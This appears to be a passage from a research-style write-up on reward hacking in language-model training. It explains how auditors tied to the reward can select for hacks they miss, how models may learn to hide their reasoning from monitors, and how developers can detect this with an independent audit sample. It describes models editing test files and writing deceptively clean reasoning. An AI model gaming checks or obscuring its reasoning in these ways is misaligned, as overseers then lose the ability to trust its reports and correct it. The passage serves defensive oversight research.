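Once an auditor's verdicts change the reward, the auditor is part of the proxy, and training can favour hacks that the auditor misses. If the auditor looks for edited test files, for example, the model may learn to get the same result another way. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since a strong verifier with blind spots would push the model towards them.

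The danger is greatest for auditors that read the model's reasoning. As Wang and colleagues note, a model under optimization pressure may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing. The audit then loses its best evidence, because the reasoning looks clean. Developers can apply this pressure by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical post, cites the company's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8 percent of the reasoning in Claude Mythos's training to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models.

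*Steering RL Training*, which introduced the LeetCode environment, compares penalties with a gentler option, screening, which drops flagged rollouts from the update. Screening doesn't push the model away from a caught hack, but it still selects for hacks the monitor misses, because only those can still earn a reward. Another gentler option is to repair or remove the faulty environment, as Anthropic did with its computer-use tasks. This takes away the reward for the hack whether or not an auditor would have recognized it.

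If audits feed into the reward, the detection sample needs a different auditor, preferably of another kind, whose verdicts never reach the trainer. For example, a full test suite could supply the penalties while people read a random sample of passes. If the test suite then finds fewer hacks over time but the readers find as many as before, the model is learning to get past the tests.
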